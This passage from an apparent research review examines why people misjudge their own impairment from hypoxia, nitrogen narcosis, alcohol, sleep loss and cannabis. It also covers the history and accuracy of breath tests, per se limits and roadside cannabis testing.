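| Air hunger | 35 of 52 (67%) | 60 of 289 (21%) |
| Dizziness | 36 of 57 (63%) | 71 of 284 (25%) |
| Tingling | 14 of 44 (32%) | 18 of 297 (6%) |

People who remembered a symptom were at least twice as likely to have it again, which gives some support to the idea of a personal signature. But people's symptoms often differed from those they remembered. About half of those who remembered impaired thinking did not report it this time. Of the 107 people who felt dizzy in the new session, 71 had not listed dizziness beforehand, and a pilot waiting for familiar symptoms might have ignored it. Another 26 people reported no symptoms at all at 25,000 feet.

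Tu and colleagues compared the new session with recollections of the old one, so some of the mismatches may come from poor memory rather than changing symptoms. This makes little difference to a pilot, because a forgotten symptom doesn't help in recognising hypoxia. Training is also difficult because trainees have to memorise their symptoms while hypoxic, and hypoxia impairs learning and memory.

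The strongest figures for training come from the US Air Force, which recorded 656 incidents of hypoxia in flight between 1976 and 1990. Tu and colleagues report that 3.8% of the 606 trained aircrew lost consciousness, compared with 94% of the 50 who had no training. Training probably helped, but the difference may also partly reflect how incidents were recorded. People who have never learned about hypoxia may not report a spell of dizziness, but others are likely to notice if they pass out. The untrained people may also have had different jobs and equipment. Only about a quarter of the trained crew recognised their hypoxia from the symptoms they had felt in the chamber.

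Better-controlled evidence is scarce. In one study that Shaw and colleagues summarise, 64% of military aircrew recognised hypoxia faster in their second training session than in their first. The study had no control group, and the aircrew had gained about 2.4 more years of flying experience between sessions. They also knew they were in a hypoxia training session, unlike a pilot whose oxygen system fails during a mission. Hanakova and colleagues cite studies in which more than 90% of trained people recognised hypoxia, but the Apache pilots, who had to recognise it while flying, had also been trained.

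According to Shaw and colleagues, earlier exposure to hypoxia, as in training, does not seem to extend the time of useful consciousness. Training does teach pilots how quickly they can become helpless, and it lets them practise what to do until they can do it with little thought. They can also watch others become confused, which is easier than noticing it in themselves. A trained pilot who waits for a familiar set of symptoms may wait too long. Shaw and colleagues advise aircrew to suspect hypoxia whenever they feel abnormal at high altitude. This will cause false alarms, but putting on a mask unnecessarily is far less harmful than leaving it off when it is needed.

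### After the oxygen returns

A pilot who has recognised hypoxia and restored the oxygen supply may still be impaired. In *Lingering Altitude Effects During Piloting and Navigation in a Synthetic Cockpit*, Beer, Morse and colleagues (2023) trained seven Air Force volunteers, none of them career pilots, to hold a simulated aircraft at a set height, speed and heading. The volunteers flew at ground-level pressure, then at three increasing altitudes up to 17,500 feet, then at ground-level pressure again.

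The volunteers' control error was 33% higher at 17,500 feet than at the start, and still 21% higher after the return to ground level. In the last seven minutes of each stage, they spent an average of 11 seconds outside the permitted limits at the start, 73 seconds at 17,500 feet and 60 seconds after the return. Every session followed the same order and nobody stayed at ground level throughout, so fatigue may account for part of the lasting decline. On a separate test, in which they levelled a tilted aircraft, the volunteers made their first move slightly faster after the return than at the start.

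Other studies have also found a delay in recovery, which researchers call a hypoxia hangover. Shaw and colleagues cite a study in which experienced jet pilots still flew a simulator worse than normal ten minutes after they started breathing pure oxygen. In another experiment, people spent 30 minutes at the equivalent of 18,000 feet, and their reaction times and brain oxygen levels took up to 24 hours to recover. Not all studies find this delay. Where it occurs, a normal reading from a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen saturation at the fingertip, would not prove that a pilot had recovered.

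### Nitrogen narcosis

Divers face a related problem even though they have enough oxygen. Pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every 10 metres of water, so a diver at 30 metres breathes air at four atmospheres, with nitrogen at about 3.2 atmospheres instead of the usual 0.8. At that pressure, nitrogen acts on the brain rather like a mild anaesthetic. Divers call the result nitrogen narcosis and often compare it to being drunk. They react more slowly, reason and remember less well, and may feel euphoric or anxious. The effect grows with depth and wears off within minutes when the diver comes up.

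When Barry Fowler and colleagues repeatedly exposed divers to narcotic pressures in a chamber, the divers came to feel less affected, but their responses in a reaction-time task remained slowed. Many divers nonetheless believe that they get used to narcosis by diving deep often.

Divers can still get better at a particular task by practising it at depth, which may partly explain why experienced divers are convinced they have become resistant to the effects of depth. But that practice won't necessarily help them in an unfamiliar emergency. Repeated exposure can therefore make self-judgement worse, much as binge drinkers felt less drunk than other students but drove just as badly. If an experienced diver and a beginner both feel clear-headed at 40 metres, the experienced diver's feeling is weaker evidence of being unimpaired.

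## Why does self-monitoring fail under impairment?

A diver at 40 metres may say he feels clear-headed while nitrogen is slowing his reactions. There are at least five possible reasons for this. Nitrogen may also impair the brain processes that check for mistakes. He may make his mistakes during lapses of attention, when he is not checking for them. He may be so used to being impaired at depth that it feels normal. He may be judging himself by a feeling that has a different cause from the slowing. Or he may know that he is slow and not say so.

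Under each explanation, an impaired person would wrongly say "I'm fine", but the remedies differ. For instance, a promise not to punish divers who admit to narcosis would help only those who know they are impaired and keep quiet about it. Researchers can tell the explanations apart to some extent because each implies a different kind of failure.

### An impaired monitor

If the ability to check for mistakes fails along with the ability to do the task, impaired people should notice a smaller share of their mistakes than usual, even when they try to. Sober people notice most of their slips in simple tasks. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022) asked 402 healthy adults to hold back a button press whenever a colour word matched the colour of its ink, and to press a second button if they failed. On average they signalled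 86% of their errors, though individuals ranged from 22% to 99%.

People can also detect such slips very fast. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes an experiment in which people who had pressed the wrong button pressed the right one an average of 179 milliseconds later. An ordinary correct response took 382 milliseconds, so they cannot have started again from the picture on the screen and must have had some internal sign of the error.

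Electrodes on the scalp can pick up what may be a sign that the brain has detected an error. This signal, the error-related negativity, is a brief negative voltage that begins just before a person presses the wrong button and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. It probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A positive wave follows within about half a second. According to Dali and colleagues, most studies find that the positive wave is larger when people are aware of their error, while the negative one is the same size whether or not they are aware.

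*Alcohol consumption impairs detection of performance errors in mediofrontal cortex* (Ridderinkhof, de Vlugt and colleagues, 2002) reported that moderate doses of alcohol shrank the error-related negativity. The participants were 14 male social drinkers, according to Scientific American's *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Clouds Brain's Ability to Detect Mistakes*. Alcohol also stopped them from adjusting after an error, when sober people usually concentrate harder, so that distracting information slows them less on the next trial.

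Ridderinkhof and colleagues concluded that alcohol impairs the brain's ability to detect mistakes. That assumes that a smaller signal means fewer detected errors.

Bartholow, Henry and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Effects on Performance Monitoring and Adjustment*, checked this by asking people about each response. They randomly gave 67 adults alcohol, a placebo or a drink they knew was alcohol-free. The alcohol group had a BAC of about 0.09 during the task. Participants saw a black or white face, which pulls people towards stereotyped mistakes, and just afterwards had half a second to decide whether a picture showed a gun or a tool. They then marked their response "sure correct", "don't know" or "sure incorrect".

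| | Alcohol-free drink | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| Size of error-related negativity (microvolts) | 7.5 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Errors recognised as errors | 72% | 81% | 87% |

Alcohol made people less accurate and shrank the signal, but the drinkers recognised more of their errors than people who knew they were sober, and were no more likely to mistake an error for a correct response.

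The drinkers may not have been better at spotting errors. They made more errors, and if the extra ones were obvious slips, the percentage they recognised would rise without any improvement in monitoring. Bartholow and colleagues acknowledge that having to judge every response may also have kept the drinkers' attention on mistakes in a way that driving does not. The later brain wave, which is associated with awareness, was smaller after alcohol too, so the drinkers may have lost some immediate awareness and made up for it in the moment before they gave each judgement. Still, they recognised 87% of their errors, which is hard to explain if they could no longer detect them.

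Evidence from brain injuries also suggests that people can know about an error without a normal early signal. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, patients with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex had an impaired early error signal but could still report their mistakes.

### Errors that no longer bother the drinker

Bartholow and colleagues propose that alcohol dulls distress about errors, so drinkers know they have made a mistake but do not mind enough to try harder. Before and after drinking, participants rated ten negative feelings, such as nervousness, from 1 to 5. The alcohol group's total fell by 1.5 points, while the placebo group's rose by about 1. In their statistical model, this change in mood accounted for part of the reduction in the error signal and, through that reduction, part of the drinkers' failure to adjust after errors.

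A questionnaire filled in before the task measures general mood, not the reaction to a particular mistake, so Cofresí and Bartholow (2020), in *Acute effects of alcohol on error-elicited negative affect*, recorded the muscle that furrows the brow while people did a similar task. Among the 74 people with usable data, errors set off a slight frown in those who knew they were sober, a weaker one in the placebo group and none in the alcohol group. This supports the idea that errors upset drinkers less. But the strength of the frown was unrelated to how people adjusted after an error in any of the groups, so the study gives less support to the idea that drinkers fail to adjust because they are less upset.

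Simply expecting to be impaired may have a similar effect. Bombeke, Schouppe and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, gave 45 men a test of naming ink colours, in which people normally slow down after a mistake. Men who knew they were sober slowed by 80 milliseconds, men with a BAC of about 0.10 by 39, and men who wrongly believed they had drunk alcohol by 43. The difference between the first and third groups narrowly missed statistical significance. After each response, a letter on the screen showed all the men whether they were right, so they cannot have slowed less because they missed their errors. Bombeke and colleagues suggest that people who expect to make mistakes are less surprised by them.

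The placebo group in Bartholow's experiment had the largest error signal of any group and adjusted more after mistakes than the drinkers did, perhaps because its members expected to be impaired and were trying to compensate. Believing they are drunk can apparently make people either more careful or more resigned.

If the distress account is right, drinkers could admit a particular mistake when asked and still fail to act on it. For example, a drunk driver who clipped the kerb could admit it to a passenger who asked, but carry on at the same speed.

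### Lapses of attention

People in these experiments had to respond every second or two, which left little time for their minds to wander, whereas drivers on an empty motorway have plenty. Psychologists call drifting off knowingly "tuning out" and drifting off without realising it "zoning out". *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* gives the example of someone lost in thought at a red light until a horn alerts them that it has turned green. If impaired people miss their failures because they zone out, they should be poor at reporting lapses unprompted but much better when someone interrupts them and asks.

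*Lost in the Sauce* (Sayette, Reichle and Schooler, 2009) tested whether alcohol makes people slower to realise that their minds have wandered. Fifty-four men drank either alcohol or a placebo, then read the opening chapters of *War and Peace* on a computer for up to half an hour. The alcohol group's BAC averaged 0.067 just before reading. The men pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out. Every two to four minutes, the computer also asked whether they were zoning out at that moment.

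The researchers excluded four men who had understood very little of the text. Among the other 50, the drinkers were zoning out at 25% of the prompts and the placebo group at 12%. But the drinkers caught themselves an average of 1.24 times, and the placebo group 1.48 times. Sayette and colleagues reasoned that people who zone out about twice as much have twice as many chances to catch themselves. At the placebo group's rate of noticing, the drinkers would have caught themselves about 3.1 times.

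The calculation is rough, because prompts measure the share of time people spend zoning out, not how often they start. The drinkers may have zoned out no more often than the others, but for twice as long each time. That would still be a failure to notice, since people usually stop zoning out when they realise they are doing it. A more serious problem is that the drinkers may have noticed but not bothered to press the key, as one might expect if alcohol makes people care less about their mistakes.

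Later results on whether alcohol increases mind-wandering are mixed. *Effects of Acute Alcohol Intoxication on Mind-Wandering and Related Attentional States*, by David, Heck and colleagues, reports preliminary findings from 44 people who did two memory tasks. When a prompt interrupted them, they chose between five descriptions of where their attention had been. Alcohol did not significantly increase mind-wandering, but it did increase distracting thoughts about the task itself. David and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may not have separated the two, because they offered only "yes" or "no" as answers. That seems unlikely to explain the reading experiment, in which the men said that their thoughts while zoning out had to do with the text only about 7% of the time. The results may instead differ because a memory task that requires constant responses leaves less room for daydreaming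 than reading does.

*Alcohol related mental imagery* found that after a small dose of alcohol, people reported less mind-wandering during a task in which they imagined scenes. But they rated their mind-wandering only after the task. If alcohol makes people less likely to notice that their minds have wandered, it would also lower these ratings.

Lapses in attention are an obvious explanation for some of the errors people make when short of sleep. One sleep-deprived volunteer in a driving simulator fell asleep at the wheel and veered off the road. Drivers can't notice such a lapse while it lasts, and if the car happens to stay in its lane, they may see no sign of it afterwards.

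### A drifting reference point

People usually judge their condition by comparing it with how they normally are. If "normal" comes to mean how they have been lately, a lasting deficit will gradually stop feeling like a deficit. People are then likely to judge a sudden impairment more accurately than one that builds up over weeks.

A simple calculation shows how this could make people feel that they have stopped getting worse. Suppose a man makes one more mistake each day than the day before, and compares each day with his average over the previous seven. On the first day he makes one mistake more than his average, on the third day 2.6 more and on the seventh day 4 more. After that the gap stays at 4 because his average rises as fast as his daily count, so he keeps feeling a bit worse than usual by the same amount, even though he makes more mistakes every day.

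That resembles the flattening sleepiness ratings of people on two weeks of short nights. But by the same calculation, someone who deteriorates twice as fast will settle at a gap of 8. In the sleep experiment, the 4-hour group deteriorated about twice as fast as the 6-hour group yet gave similar sleepiness ratings, so drift in this simple form cannot be the whole explanation. Sleepiness ratings are also less open to drift than answers to a question such as "Are you slower than usual?", because the steps on a scale like the KSS describe definite states, such as fighting sleep.

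This explanation would also fit experienced divers who come to feel less affected by narcosis but remain slow, and people who are used to six hours of sleep and consider themselves well rested. In both cases, however, the cause may be a weaker feeling of impairment rather than a new standard for judging it. Researchers could tell these apart by asking people to estimate their reaction time in milliseconds, and then showing them a recording of how they performed when rested.

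There is better evidence that a fresh comparison helps. The volunteers on lorazepam and the helicopter crews on low oxygen could identify the impaired session fairly well after experiencing both it and a normal one. They were impaired only briefly, so their results are not evidence about drift over weeks. But if people need a recent normal day to judge themselves by, those who have not had one for a month will be at a disadvantage.

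### Feelings with a different cause

A feeling can warn people of an impairment only if the two rise and fall together. They often do not in people who are short of oxygen or sobering up after drinking. If the feeling and the impairment have partly separate causes, caffeine, for instance, should also be able to change one without the other.

In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, Lowrie and Brownlow had 30 volunteers, aged 21 on average, drive a simulator in three conditions: rested, after 24 hours awake, and after enough wine for a BAC of about 0.06. In each condition, the volunteers drove once, drank a cup of coffee and drove again. They rated their own ability to drive from 1 (unable) to 5 (completely capable), and the researchers measured how far the car strayed from an ideal path.

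| | Self-rating before coffee | Self-rating after coffee | Lane deviation before coffee | Lane deviation after coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 4.70 | 4.87 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Awake for 24 hours | 2.53 | 3.40 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| After alcohol | 2.83 | 3.37 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

After coffee, the sleep-deprived drivers felt much more capable, but their steering was worse and they braked no faster. They also felt less sleepy, with an average rating of 6.8 instead of 7.9 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale.

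Most of the decline in driving after coffee probably came from boredom or fatigue, not the coffee. The coffee run always came second, and the rested drivers' lane deviation also rose on the second run, by 0.07 compared with 0.09 for the sleep-deprived.

It is also unclear whether the caffeine made them feel better. A cup contained only 60 to 85 mg, and there was no comparison with decaffeinated coffee. The drivers may have felt more capable because they believed coffee works, which is what Britain's Highway Code suggests. Those who had been up all night also took the test at about 7 a.m., when the body clock starts to make people more alert. Whatever the reason, their confidence rose by almost a full point, but their driving did not improve.

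The tired drivers kept some insight, since they still rated themselves well below their rested level after coffee. Across the conditions, people who felt more impaired tended to drive worse. Larger doses of caffeine may be less misleading. Lowrie and Brownlow cite studies in which 150 to 250 mg did improve the driving of people who had slept badly.

Comparing only the first runs, before any coffee, avoids most of these problems. The volunteers felt about equally impaired by alcohol and by the night awake, but on average their reactions were 0.63 seconds slower than normal after the night awake and only 0.12 seconds slower after alcohol. As with the students who felt more intoxicated on alcohol than on cannabis but weaved less, how impaired the volunteers felt did not match their measured impairment. The order of the conditions was not random, though, so practice may have affected the size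 of the gap.

Many people have worried that energy drinks have the same effect, hiding drinkers' drunkenness from them without reducing it. A trial by Ferreira and colleagues popularized this idea. In it, 26 young men drank alcohol, an energy drink or both. The energy drink did not improve their coordination or reaction time, but it changed their ratings of four symptoms, including weakness and poor coordination. However, the men rated 18 symptoms in all, so we would expect about one significant result by chance.

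*Effects of alcohol mixed with energy drink and alcohol alone* (Ulbrich, Hemberger and colleagues, 2013) repeated the trial with 52 men. Each man had a different drink on each of four days: a placebo, vodka, vodka with 80 mg of caffeine, and vodka with a can of energy drink. The men wore nose clips, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which drink was which. Alcohol clearly increased several symptoms, such as dizziness and weakness. Adding caffeine or an energy drink made no significant difference to any of the 18 symptoms measured. This is better evidence than the original trial, but it applies to one can of energy drink and a peak breath alcohol reading of about 0.06, and many people drink more alcohol and more energy drink than that on a night out.

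Reviewers still disagree about whether caffeine makes drinkers feel less drunk. *The Safety of Ingested Caffeine* reports that in many laboratory studies, people felt less intoxicated when they had energy drinks with alcohol. *The Alcohol Mixed with Energy Drink Debate*, a commentary, argues that less than 300 mg of caffeine generally doesn't change how impaired drinkers are or how drunk they feel. Caffeine might also mislead people by restoring only some of their abilities. In an experiment described in *Caffeinated Alcoholic Beverages*, an energy drink made drinkers respond faster to a signal but did not help them hold back a response when they should. They might have taken their faster reactions as a sign that they had sobered up.

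### Knowing and not saying

The remaining possibility is that self-monitoring still works, and people notice their impairment but conceal it. If so, their answers should change depending on who is asking and what they could lose by admitting it, while their performance stays the same. For drivers, the direct test is to compare their answers when their licence is at stake with their answers when it is not.

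Several groups show signs of such concealment. Many bus drivers were reluctant to tell their company that they felt ill, and professional drivers with sleep apnoea had good reason to play down their sleepiness. Even in an experiment, one helicopter pilot kept quiet about his hypoxia until the debriefing.

Concealment explains much less of what happens in laboratories. Volunteers whose sleep was restricted had little to gain by hiding their sleepiness, and those who believed they were in a study of impairment may even have exaggerated it. The drinkers reading *War and Peace* readily admitted to zoning out when prompted by the computer. People can also stay silent without being afraid, because someone who is busy, or whom alcohol has made indifferent, may not think the matter worth raising.

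### Which failures can honesty and effort overcome?

For drinkers near the legal limit, the evidence suggests that alcohol dulls concern about mistakes more than the ability to detect them. When asked, they can still recognise most of their mistakes in a simple task, but they do less about them. In a dull task, their minds may wander for longer before they notice. Bartholow and colleagues think that much higher doses may impair detection as well.

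The effect of sleep loss on self-judgment seems to depend on how people lost the sleep. After one night awake, most know that they are impaired, and their main difficulty is lapses they cannot observe. After many short nights, they rate themselves only slightly sleepier than usual even as their attention gets worse, which may be partly because the standard they judge themselves by drifts. There is also some evidence that sleep loss impairs monitoring itself. In one experiment, people noticed fewer of their errors after three short nights, though not after a single night awake.

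At first, pilots short of oxygen have no feeling that warns them they are impaired. If they then become confused, they probably also lose the ability to monitor themselves, but the experiments have hardly tested this. The healthy adults who took eszopiclone also seem to have had no warning feeling, since they felt normal the next morning while their coordination was still impaired.

Honesty fully solves only the problem of people hiding their impairment. An honest person can still misjudge how impaired they are, and trying harder doesn't always help, because someone who has lost the ability to monitor themselves would be checking with the same damaged ability. Motivation doesn't reliably prevent indifference either, because a driver who cares a great deal about safety before drinking may care less after four drinks. He would do better to decide how he is getting home before he starts drinking.

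Lapses of attention are easier to deal with, as long as someone else asks about them. A passenger who asks a tired driver every few minutes whether he has been nodding off may get a truthful "yes" that the driver would not have volunteered. People whose standard for normal performance has drifted need a record of how they performed when they were well, such as last month's reaction times.

When feeling impaired and being impaired have separate causes, people can report their feelings accurately and still mislead themselves and others about how impaired they are. They can judge better by reasoning from what they know. A woman who took a sleeping pill at midnight may feel wide awake at seven, but she can reason that the drug may still impair her after only seven hours and decide not to drive.

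## Why are drivers tested instead of asked, and how good are the tests?

A police officer who stops a driver may ask how much he has had to drink, but any case against the driver will usually rest on a breath or blood test. In Britain and the United States, these chemical tests replaced the opinions of police officers and doctors. Drivers could never clear themselves by saying that they felt fit to drive, so the history does not suggest that the tests were adopted because drunk people cannot judge themselves.

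### From a doctor's opinion to a blood sample

Britain's Licensing Act of 1872 made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, a horse or a steam engine, but did not define "drunk". Under the Road Traffic Act of 1930, prosecutors had to show that drink had left a motorist incapable of properly controlling the vehicle. The evidence typically came from a police doctor, who smelled the suspect's breath, looked at his pupils and had him walk along a line or repeat a tongue-twister. A British Medical Association committee had concluded in 1927 that no single test of this kind could settle whether someone was drunk. Doctors for the prosecution and defence could disagree, and a suspect could sober up a little while waiting for his own doctor.

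Erik Widmark, a physiologist at Lund in Sweden, published a practical alternative in 1922 that needed only about a tenth of a gram of blood from a fingertip or earlobe. He placed the blood in a sealed flask above a measured amount of dichromate, a chemical that reacts with alcohol, and warmed the flask so that the alcohol evaporated. The less dichromate remained, the more alcohol the blood had contained.

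Widmark also worked out how BAC depends on the amount a person drinks. In the units used here, his formula is roughly:

BAC ≈ grams of alcohol ÷ (10 × r × body weight in kg) − 0.015 × hours since drinking began

The factor r is included because alcohol spreads through the body's water but hardly enters fat. It averages about 0.68 in men and 0.55 in women. An 80 kg man who drinks 50 grams of alcohol, about two-thirds of a bottle of wine, would reach 0.092 if he absorbed it all at once, and would be down to 0.062 two hours after he started drinking.

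A careful drinker attempts this calculation when he counts his drinks instead of trusting how he feels. The result is only approximate, because people clear alcohol at rates from about 0.010 to 0.025 an hour. The same man could be at 0.042 or at 0.072, even if he knew exactly how much he had drunk.

In 1936, Norway became the first country to set a numerical blood-alcohol limit for drivers, at 0.05. In the United States, the biochemist Rolla Harger wanted a test that did not require blood. With his "Drunkometer", a suspect blew up a balloon, and the operator passed the breath through a purple solution until the alcohol removed the colour. The less breath this took, the more alcohol the breath contained. Police in Indianapolis first used the device on New Year's Eve 1938.

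Indiana's 1939 law treated the test result as evidence about the driver's condition. A BAC of 0.15 or more counted towards a finding of intoxication, and one below 0.05 counted against it. For results in between, the court decided on other evidence.

The Drunkometer was awkward to carry and operate. In 1954 Robert Borkenstein, a captain in the Indiana State Police, built the Breathalyzer, which took a fixed volume of air from the end of a breath and passed it through a yellow dichromate solution. Alcohol made the yellow fade, and a light-sensitive cell measured how much. An officer with modest training could get a reading within minutes.

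### Grand Rapids and the British breathalyser

To choose a limit, lawmakers needed to know how the risk of a crash rises with BAC. Borkenstein and his colleagues measured this in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962 and 1963. They tested 5,985 drivers who had been in crashes and 7,590 who had not. They stopped the second group at the places and times of earlier crashes. If drivers at a certain BAC make up a larger share of the crashes than of the passing traffic, their risk must be higher. The researchers estimated that the risk was about twice the sober level at a BAC of 0.06, six or seven times at 0.10 and 25 times at 0.15.

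Drivers with a BAC between 0.01 and 0.04 had crashed less often than drivers with no alcohol in their blood, but the difference disappeared when later researchers compared people with similar drinking habits. People who drank often were safer drivers than people who rarely drank, whatever their BAC at the time, and they made up much of the group with a little alcohol in their blood.

From October 1967, Britain's Road Safety Act made it an offence to drive with a BAC above 0.08. Police could demand a roadside breath test from a driver who had crashed, committed a moving traffic offence or given them reason to suspect drinking. The government counted 1,152 fewer deaths in the first year.

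Deaths can fall for many reasons, such as better roads or bad weather that keeps people at home, so the American sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at when the casualties fell. In *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973), he reported that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped by about two-thirds as soon as the law took effect, with no comparable drop during commuting hours, when few people had been drinking. This difference is strong evidence that the law caused the fall.

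The effect did not last. By the mid-1970s, the share of dead drivers who were over the limit was higher than before the Act. Ross argued that publicity had led drivers to expect a test, and that they then learned from experience that a test was unlikely.

Most British drivers never took a breath test in 1967. They were no better at judging their own impairment than the year before, but they had more to lose by driving after drinking. So the breathalyser saved lives largely by influencing the decision whether to drive, which drivers still made on their own.

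### What a test gives a court

Observers are not much better than drinkers at judging drunkenness. In an experiment by Langenbucher and Nathan (1983), social drinkers, bartenders and police officers watched people who had drunk different amounts and judged how intoxicated they were. The observers were correct about a quarter of the time. In the road tests of sleeping pills, driving instructors also missed milder impairment, seeing no difference after a dose that measurably increased weaving.

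A driver facing a fine or the loss of a licence also has a reason to lie. American police cannot force him to answer either, because the Constitution protects suspects from having to testify against themselves. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that a blood sample is physical evidence, not testimony. The police may therefore, under some conditions, take a sample from a suspect who refuses to say how much he drank.

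The police would need tests even if all drinkers knew exactly how impaired they were, because a driver who knows he is drunk can still deny it. The existence of breath tests is therefore no evidence that drinkers misjudge themselves, and that evidence has to come from experiments.

### How a breath test infers blood alcohol

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs until the two are in balance, so more alcohol in the blood means more in the breath. American instruments are built on the assumption that a given volume of blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. Borkenstein's machine used 52.5 ml of breath, which at that ratio holds about as much alcohol as a fortieth of a millilitre of blood. Most modern police-station instruments measure how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs, while handheld ones usually measure the small electric current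 that alcohol produces in a fuel cell.

The true ratio differs between people and over the course of an evening. For someone whose BAC is exactly 0.080, an instrument that assumes 2,100 would give these readings:

| Actual ratio of blood to breath alcohol | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.088 |
| 2,100 | 0.080 |
| 2,300 | 0.073 |
| 2,700 | 0.062 |

The average ratio is closer to 2,300, so the American assumption usually favours the driver. Britain's limits for breath and blood imply a ratio of about 2,300, and New Zealand's imply 2,000. Many laws avoid the dispute by setting a separate limit for breath, so prosecutors do not have to convert the reading into a BAC.

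A recent drink or a burp can leave alcohol in the mouth and make a breath reading far too high, so officers wait about 15 minutes before an evidential test and usually take two samples. Breath carries roughly 6 or 7% more alcohol for each degree Celsius it warms, so a fever raises the reading. Holding one's breath before the test also raises it, and breathing fast lowers it.

The delay before the test can matter more than any of these. Even an accurate reading of 0.07 two hours after a crash doesn't establish the driver's BAC when he crashed. If his BAC was falling throughout at 0.015 an hour, it was 0.10 at the time of the crash. If he had just finished several quick drinks when he crashed, it may have been well below 0.07.

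### When the number is the offence

Indiana's 1939 law still allowed a defendant with a high reading to argue that he had been fit to drive. Laws like Britain's of 1967 don't allow that defence, because they make it a crime simply to drive with that much alcohol in the body. Lawyers call this a per se limit. It works much like a speed limit, which applies even to skilled drivers on empty roads.

California has both kinds of offence. Its vehicle code forbids driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or above, and also forbids driving by anyone too impaired to drive with the caution of a sober person, whatever their level. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking for public comment, makes the same distinction. It uses "drunk driving" for driving at or above the legal threshold and "alcohol-impaired driving" for any loss of driving skill, which can begin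 at lower levels.

American limits have fallen from 0.15 to 0.10 and then to 0.08, though alcohol affects drivers the same way it did in 1939. Each limit reflects a decision about how much risk to tolerate. Under any limit, some people who were driving normally will be convicted and others who were not will be missed, including some who drive worse at 0.05 when their BAC is falling than they did at 0.05 when it was rising. A limit is still reasonable for alcohol, because risk rises steeply with BAC across the population and a driver can avoid the offence by not drinking. But drinkers near the limit have to estimate their BAC, which they cannot feel and often guess wrongly.

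### Why a THC limit works less well

Some American states have copied the approach for cannabis. Washington, for example, set a limit of 5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood. But unlike alcohol, THC peaks in the blood within minutes of smoking and then falls steeply as it moves into other tissues, including the brain and fat. In the San Diego trial described earlier, cannabis smokers drove almost as badly after 90 minutes as after 30, although most of the THC would have left their blood by then.

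*Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence* (Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues, 2023) reports that THC levels in the blood do not correlate with driving performance. Regular users can also have detectable THC for days after the impairment has gone. A daily user who last smoked yesterday can therefore be over a legal blood limit, while an occasional user who smoked two hours before the police drew his blood can be under it.

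### Testing for cannabis at the roadside

Without a useful chemical level, police rely on watching the driver, much as doctors did before Widmark. Field sobriety tests standardise this by having the officer count specified mistakes, called clues, on short tasks such as walking heel to toe along a line, turning and coming back. Researchers validated the main tests against BAC, not driving performance, and did not validate them for cannabis.

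Marcotte and colleagues examined how well the tests work for cannabis in 184 participants from the San Diego trial. Eleven police instructors, trained to the highest level in recognising drug impairment, gave the tests without knowing who had smoked THC. About 70 minutes after smoking, participants did the walk and turn, stood on one leg and touched a finger to their nose. The officers also checked whether participants' eyes converged on a near object, and had them estimate 30 seconds while standing with their eyes closed.

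The officers classed as impaired 98 of the 121 people who had smoked THC (81.0%) and 31 of the 63 who had smoked the placebo (49.2%). So the tests picked up an effect of the drug, but almost half of the placebo group also failed.

Some clues hardly distinguished the THC group from the placebo group. In the balance test, officers saw trembling eyelids in 79% of both groups. On the walk and turn, 50% of the THC group turned incorrectly, as did almost half of the placebo group. When participants estimated 30 seconds, the THC group was slightly more accurate, with a median of 32 seconds against 34. Swaying while standing on one leg was a more useful clue, seen in 84% of the THC group and 56% of the placebo group.

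The officers' expectations may have played a part. They knew the study was about cannabis and that the researchers had screened out people with other drugs in their system. They guessed the treatment of 128 people they had classed as impaired, and for 127 of them they guessed THC. Yet they also knew many participants would get a placebo. Marcotte and colleagues found no other differences between the placebo participants who failed and those who passed, including in their cannabis habits, the traces of THC in their blood and their driving.

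*Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging* also found false alarms. A trained officer spent 45 to 60 minutes on a fuller set of tests and still judged over 21% of participants impaired after a placebo. Some earlier studies reported false-alarm rates close to zero, but research staff rather than trained officers gave the tests.

### What a failed test means

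Suppose police test 1,000 drivers, 100 of them impaired, and the tests flag impaired drivers as often as they flagged the THC group and unimpaired drivers as often as they flagged the placebo group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Not impaired | 443 | 457 | 900 |
| Total | 524 | 476 | 1,000 |

Only 81 of the 524 drivers who fail, about 15.5%, are impaired. The tests catch most impaired drivers, but unimpaired drivers are nine times as common, and about half of them fail too.

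Even this is generous, because having smoked THC is not the same as being impaired by it. Marcotte and colleagues also compared the officers' verdicts with performance in the driving simulator. The tests flagged 80.9% of the people who drove badly and 64.3% of those who did not. At these rates, only about 12% of the flagged drivers in the example would be impaired. The simulator is an imperfect standard too, since a driver can do badly there and cope on a familiar road, but driving badly in it is closer to what the law is meant to prevent than having smoked THC is.

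Police usually test drivers they already suspect. If an officer has seen a car drift across the line and smelled cannabis through the window, the chance that the driver is impaired might already be 50%. A failed test would then raise it to 62% based on the placebo comparison, or 56% based on the simulator comparison. Most of the evidence against the driver would still come from what the officer noticed before the test.

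A saliva test can keep officers from classing sober people as impaired. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis*, found that the number of placebo participants classed as impaired fell to zero if officers also required at least 2 nanograms of THC per millilitre of saliva. However, these participants had been told to avoid cannabis for at least two days, so there was little THC left to detect. More importantly, a positive result indicates recent use, and cannot distinguish the smokers who are driving badly from the many who are not.

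### Breathalysers that control the ignition

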